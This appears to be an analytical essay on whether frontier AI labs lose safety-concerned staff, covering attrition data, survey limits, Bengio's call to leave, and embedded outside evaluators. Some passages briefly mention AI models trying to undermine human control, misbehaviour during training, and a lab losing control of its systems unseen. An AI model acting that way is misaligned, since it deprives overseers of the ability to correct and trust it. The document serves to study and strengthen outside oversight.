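The best-known attrition figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In August 2024, Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported his estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* reports that about 14 people had left and 16 remained, but mistakenly calls the whole group the Superalignment team. Some later retellings changed "nearly half" to "more than half". Kokotajlo had himself left in April, so he was presumably counting some of the departures from outside.

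Losing 14 of 30 people is a lot, even for a technology company. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, so about 18% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year. The comparison is rough because SignalFire's figure covers different people and years, but the safety group's losses were unusually high unless Kokotajlo's count is badly wrong.

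The count doesn't show that the most pessimistic members left. OpenAI had just dissolved the Superalignment team and lost both of the team's leaders, and people often leave when a good manager does. Nor does the count show that those who left quit the industry. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, which began in 2021 when seven OpenAI employees left, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Because some of the people who leave OpenAI join Anthropic, departures like these can make each lab more uniform without changing the total number of pessimists at labs.

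OpenAI also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. Thirty safety specialists would have been 3.9% of the staff at the smaller size and 1.8% at the larger, and the 16 who remained were 0.9%. Growth and departures therefore each cut the group's share of the staff by about half.

The more recent figures cover whole companies. SignalFire put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic and 78% for Google DeepMind, both higher than OpenAI's. Zarkesh also wrote that "not many people leave Anthropic". High retention could mean staff are content with how the company handles risk. It could also mean people with serious doubts rarely join, or that they join but stay because leaving before their shares vest would cost them too much.

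News reports of several resignations in one week, like those of February 2026, can't fill the gap. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Olson estimated, and 18% leave each year, about three would leave in an ordinary month. So a few resignations close together don't indicate an exodus. They are more informative when several people independently give the same reason.

Counting safety staff won't show how many pessimists a lab has either, because labs move people between teams. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. This may be very good for safety, but the company hired those researchers for their skill at making models stronger, so the safety teams could grow while their average level of worry falls.

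### How views change on the job

A lab could also lose its pessimists without anyone leaving, if they come to agree with their colleagues. Vendrov's memoir gives an unusually detailed example. By November 2022, about a month into the period he describes, he doubted that Anthropic's alignment methods would work for much more capable models. But he found his colleagues brilliant and the leaders receptive to criticism, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much. He decided to be more open-minded and "swallow [his] doubts". In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed that something was wrong, but he found his colleagues very persuasive and couldn't win any arguments with them.

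An outsider can't tell whether this was social pressure or a junior researcher learning that he was wrong, because both would feel like losing a series of arguments to clever people. His gut feeling never changed, and he responded by planning to work harder and find better evidence, which suggests that it was partly pressure. He later told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, and the manager suggested working longer hours so that he could do both those projects and what the company needed.

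Zarkesh describes a subtler pressure on what staff think of rival labs. Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by its distrust of rivals, so the better its staff think of OpenAI, the harder they find it to defend their own work on safety grounds. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruists and that this makes the problem worse, because people who have built their identity on doing good find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful. On this account, Anthropic's staff could be too pessimistic about Sam Altman even if they are fairly realistic about AI.

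Zarkesh realised only after he left how much motivated reasoning he had been doing. That fits the idea that an insular workplace had distorted his judgement, and IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that he called the culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. But he then spent three months talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and their views could also have influenced him. IT之家 reports that these conversations made him more certain that leaving was right. Having given up a good job, he also had a motive to believe that.

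Amodei has unusual opportunities to shape what Anthropic's staff think. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post, he leads by writing essays and long Slack memos and by giving a company-wide talk twice a month, which staff jokingly call a "Dario Vision Quest". Because he often writes about AI's dangers, his influence could make staff both more frightened of the technology and more confident in the company. Hubinger and Marks express both attitudes in public.

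Coxon's views changed in the other direction. In the New York Magazine interview, as 不懂经 relays it, he recalled that the job felt at first much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. By the end he was frightened of the models the company was about to train, or at least the generation after them. Working at a lab can evidently make a person more worried, because employees learn about dangerous capabilities before anyone else.

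The Next Web reports that Coxon described colleagues who see the hazards and carry on because of competitors, which suggests fatalism more than optimism. A fatalist may rate the risk as high as any critic does but no longer thinks their own choice affects it. Gao heard the same argument at OpenAI, where people justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist, has spent more time than most outsiders asking lab researchers what they believe. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she interviews them off the record for about an hour, and that she asks how optimistic or pessimistic they are. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea. Many expected AI to displace a large number of jobs within a few years. Their reasons for building it anyway included optimism about the long run,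 a belief that the technology was inevitable, and a wish to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass".

Those answers show that pessimism about jobs is common at the labs, but a researcher can expect mass unemployment without expecting extinction. Sun also met influential people in AI who seemed indifferent to whether humans stay in control, though she doesn't think this view is common at the labs. Her interviewees were friends, acquaintances and strangers, not a random sample, and nobody else can count their answers because she promised to keep the conversations off the record.

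In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become a low-status label for anyone who wants to be careful, and Sun thinks it discourages impressionable young people who haven't yet chosen a career from working on safety. She thinks technical safety research is partly protected because well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks. If she's right, the label would mostly discourage people from policy work and from arguing for a slowdown, which again affects the conclusion more than the estimate.

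### What surveys can and can't show

A fair test would compare lab employees with similar researchers elsewhere. The usual benchmark for the wider field is a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% to a question that specifically mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI.

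Hubinger's estimate is a good deal more pessimistic than the second figure, although Nolan called them close. His estimate covers only extinction within the next decade, while the survey had no deadline and also counted outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. We can't infer the average at Anthropic from one person's estimate. The survey is also four years old, and many researchers have probably changed their minds since.

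A low response rate can badly distort such a comparison. Suppose that 20% of researchers are very worried, and that 28% of the very worried reply to a survey, compared with 14% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be about 17%, but a third of the respondents would be very worried. If worried lab employees were less likely than their colleagues to answer a separate survey, perhaps because they feared that their managers would see their answers, the two surveys could show a large gap between the labs and the wider field even if none existed.

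In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a more targeted survey. He sent two questions to 117 people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several nonprofits and university groups. Only 44 replied, and their answers ranged from close to zero to more than 90%. With so few people from each employer and such a wide range of answers, only a very large difference between lab staff and the others could be distinguished from chance.

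### A study that could settle the question

Most of the evidence so far is testimony, and every item has at least one plausible rival explanation.

| Evidence | Kind | Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's careers page, which uses the word "mission" six times | Document | Applying | Many companies advertise a mission |
| The share-price question, in Axios | Testimony from applicants and former staff | Hiring | It screens for greed, not optimism |
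| Worried people refusing to join OpenAI | Testimony, which Gao offered as a guess | Applying | Some preferred another lab |
| Hubinger's estimate of the risk | Document, but for one person | Promotion | He may be an exception |
| Senior staff being more worried | Testimony from Marks | Promotion | Early hires hold the senior jobs |
| 14 of 30 people leaving OpenAI in 2024 | Count, by one former employee | Leaving | OpenAI had just dissolved their best-known team |
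| Motivated reasoning at Anthropic | Testimony from Zarkesh | Changing minds | His new contacts changed his views |
| A filter on wanting to stop, not on fear | Inference | Applying and leaving | Journalists seek out people who leave in protest |

A better study would separately measure fear of catastrophe, the belief that the company does harm, and the belief that development should stop. It would need different methods to study who joins, who rises and who leaves.

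Hiring is easier to study than promotion or departure, because a lab could run an experiment. Researchers would write transcripts of culture interviews and give each interviewer a random version of each one to score. All versions would contain the same answers about skill, honesty and teamwork, but the candidate would either express no view on catastrophe, put its chance at 30%, or say that the company shouldn't train its next model. The study would need about 385 scores for each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 50% to 40%. A hundred interviewers scoring 12 transcripts each would be enough, and slightly more than enough if interviewers differ a lot in how strict they are.

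A study of promotion and leaving would give new employees a short questionnaire in their first week and again every year, and an outside organisation would match the answers to personnel records. If 20% of unworried recruits and 35% of worried ones left within two years, about 135 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A company of more than 5,000 people that is still growing could recruit that many quickly. The study should compare people who joined in the same year and do similar work, or it would repeat the problem with Marks's remark. It should also record where people go, since moving to another lab is different from leaving the industry.

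Applying is the hardest step to study because the most important people never contact the lab. Researchers would have to find them earlier, for example by surveying everyone who finishes a machine-learning doctorate or a safety fellowship in a given year and paying them enough that most reply. A year later, they could ask the same people which labs they had applied to, whether they had turned down an offer, and why.

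The results could distinguish the two kinds of filter. If labs select against fear, interviewers would mark down the candidate who put the risk at 30%, and frightened recruits would leave sooner. If labs select against the conclusion that training should stop, interviewers would rate that candidate as highly as the neutral one and mark down only the candidate who opposed training the next model. If interviewers treated all three alike but opponents of training still made up a tiny share of recruits, most of the filtering would happen before anyone applied, and a lab that wanted such people would have to persuade them to apply.

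## Whether the same people would do more from outside

Some worried researchers never join a frontier lab, and others quit once they lose trust in it. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking the rest to leave too. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, including both safety staff and people who build stronger models.

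### Bengio's appeal

Bengio argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a less careful rival or China would otherwise build advanced AI first, because he thinks no company or country is prepared to build it safely. He also doesn't expect enough regulation in time. He writes that independent projects could offer another path, but that they lack "time, and people like you".

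He grants that lab staff have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He says he isn't judging them and asks only for honest reflection, though in the letter he also tells anyone who truly puts safety first that "it is time for you to leave".

Bengio describes his own past as a warning. For years he played down colleagues' concerns because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix, but after ChatGPT he could no longer believe this. His experience is a good reason for lab staff to check their own reasoning, but it can't show that they are wrong.

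Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter is partly a recruitment advertisement for it. He writes that in October Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work, and that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions instead of pursuing goals. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that developers could turn such a predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio has proposed using Scientist AI to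 block dangerous actions by other companies' agents, but those companies would have to agree to adopt it, and safety staff inside labs already face the same difficulty.

The appeal is stronger for people who build models, like Jacob Coxon, because the race loses a little labour when they stop. A safety researcher's departure hardly changes the speed of the race, so it helps only if that person does something more useful elsewhere.

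### Why some stay and others go

Most of the answers from people who stay predate Bengio's argument. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out, which gives him direct influence over a frontier model. In a statement quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning but said he believed that Anthropic "is trying its best". Paul Christiano did the opposite of what Bengio recommends and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team in September.

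Many also worry about who would replace them if they left. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

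Benton's reason for leaving is more specific than Bengio's. Benton argues that governments won't find the will to restrain AI as long as "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible, which an employee can't do.

Researchers who leave usually lose access, which can change their conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models undermines that argument and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

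Former employees can criticise a lab more freely, brief governments without asking an employer, and do work that several labs can use. But they still can't publish the lab's secrets, and they lose easy contact with the engineers who could put a safety method into the product.

Researchers have less money to work with outside the labs. By August, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That pays for a good deal of testing, but it wouldn't go far towards training frontier models. Bengio is seeking billions, which suggests he knows LawZero's $200 million won't either. Leaving can also mean giving up shares. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, so someone in Benton's position would have to give up any Anthropic shares to meet that standard when evaluating Anthropic. Losing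 the shares is a real sacrifice, but it removes one motive for reading the evidence optimistically.

### Outsiders with a desk at the lab

Embedded evaluators are meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Those tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

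Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

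Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, with six staff for four months | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
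| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce likewise describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

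The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious, because those are the models the public knows least about. But OpenAI has agreed to terms that make the limits easier to see. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI's own testers normally reach that committee through the company's leadership. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

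Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they break Altman's promise, and he compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The work can still be useful. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it expects to agree on broader access in early 2027.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) disputes Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to lab staff, and that the building it works from also hosts some lab staff.

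Gyges is right about authority. The complaint about independence is harder to judge, because few people outside this social circle know how to test a frontier model, and METR has criticised Anthropic despite those ties. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks it reviewed were low, so nobody knows how the company would treat an evaluator who concluded that they were high.

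### What METR corrected at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of what outsiders can do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

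METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

More importantly, METR concluded in November that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

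Safety staff can therefore have full access and still produce a report that is too reassuring. Both faults made the models look less risky, as one would expect if the company's interests had influenced the staff who wrote it. But an honest mistake is at least as likely as a biased one. Two errors would both favour the company a quarter of the time by chance alone. METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected such a large speed-up.

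The correction also came late. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date that the August report's assessment covered. METR's estimate of the doubling time implies that the time horizon of the best models had roughly doubled by then. An evaluator inside the lab could object much earlier, while staff are still drafting the report.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met its acceleration threshold. It had already told investors that it might do so imminently, so METR doesn't deserve all the credit. But the review let outsiders check the company's position. Four days before the declaration, Cotra wrote that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted evidence and relied on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy.

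Anthropic's terms for reviewers have improved quickly. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions to that review. For the November reviews, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings. Readers could therefore tell that much of the evidence was missing, though they couldn't judge the missing evidence.

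Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Outside scrutiny still depended mainly on the company's willingness to invite it.

### What governments can see

Unlike nonprofits, government institutes don't depend on donors, and their staff can use classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it sees only what companies agree to show it.

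The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and access to general-purpose models on the European market. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear how much of a lab's internal work these powers cover.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish. Lawmakers would still need experts to interpret it, and people who have worked at a lab would be especially useful.

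Outside evaluators who rely on voluntary access also can't test the internal models of companies that don't grant it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI did not.

### If many careful people left at once

One departure has little effect on a large lab, but Bengio is asking a whole group to go. Suppose a safety researcher's work inside a lab is worth 1, a replacement's work there would be worth *r*, and the researcher's own work outside would be worth *q*. Leaving helps when

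*r* + *q* > 1

In the earlier example of a single hire, the replacement was 60% as good (*r* = 0.6), so the leaver would have to be more than 40% as useful outside as inside for leaving to do more good. If 100 people left together, the lab would have to hire much further down its applicant list, and *r* might fall to 0.3. Each of the 100 would then have to be more than 70% as useful outside. Bengio could reply that safety work at labs is worth so little that almost any useful outside job would be better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the inside work is worth.

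The nearest real case is OpenAI in 2024, when nearly half of its staff working on long-term risks left within several months. Olson counted about 200 safety staff there in 2026, which suggests that a lab can hire as many people as it loses, though the two figures probably cover different kinds of work. Benton's former colleagues fear that the replacements are less careful, but nobody has compared them with the people who left.

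There is better evidence that labs would lose informed voices. Nolan points out that Coxon's resignation, unlike earlier ones, had the public support of senior people still at Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson could hardly dismiss Hubinger as a disgruntled former employee. Embedded evaluators also need candid people to talk to. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen staff interviews, and Apollo's agreement gives it access to OpenAI researchers who can explain the data. If the most worried staff had all left, evaluators would be interviewing the people least inclined to point out a problem.

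Departures have strengthened outside bodies a little. Benton chose METR, and 不懂经 reports that former lab employees founded independent audit organisations such as AVERI. But these bodies can take only a limited number of people at once. Anthropic gave access to six METR employees and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, so if 100 people left the labs, most would have to work without a lab's data. Some might start or join another lab. The best-known group to leave a lab over safety left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic.

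A mass departure would almost certainly attract public attention, since Coxon's resignation alone did. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes that attention largely to timing, because the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. Altman promised embedded evaluators three days after Coxon resigned, so public alarm may have played a part. OpenAI's terms were narrower two months later, which suggests that such pressure can fade quickly.

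Attention also produced a backlash. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a campaign accusing people who warn about AI of belonging to a paid influence operation. He argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the campaign and that it gained influence with politicians and the White House. A coordinated departure funded by safety donors would be an easy target for the same accusation.

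A smaller, planned move would avoid several of these problems. If ten experienced researchers left a lab for evaluators that already had jobs for them, the lab could replace them without lowering its standards much, and plenty of worried colleagues would remain to answer questions from the researchers who left.
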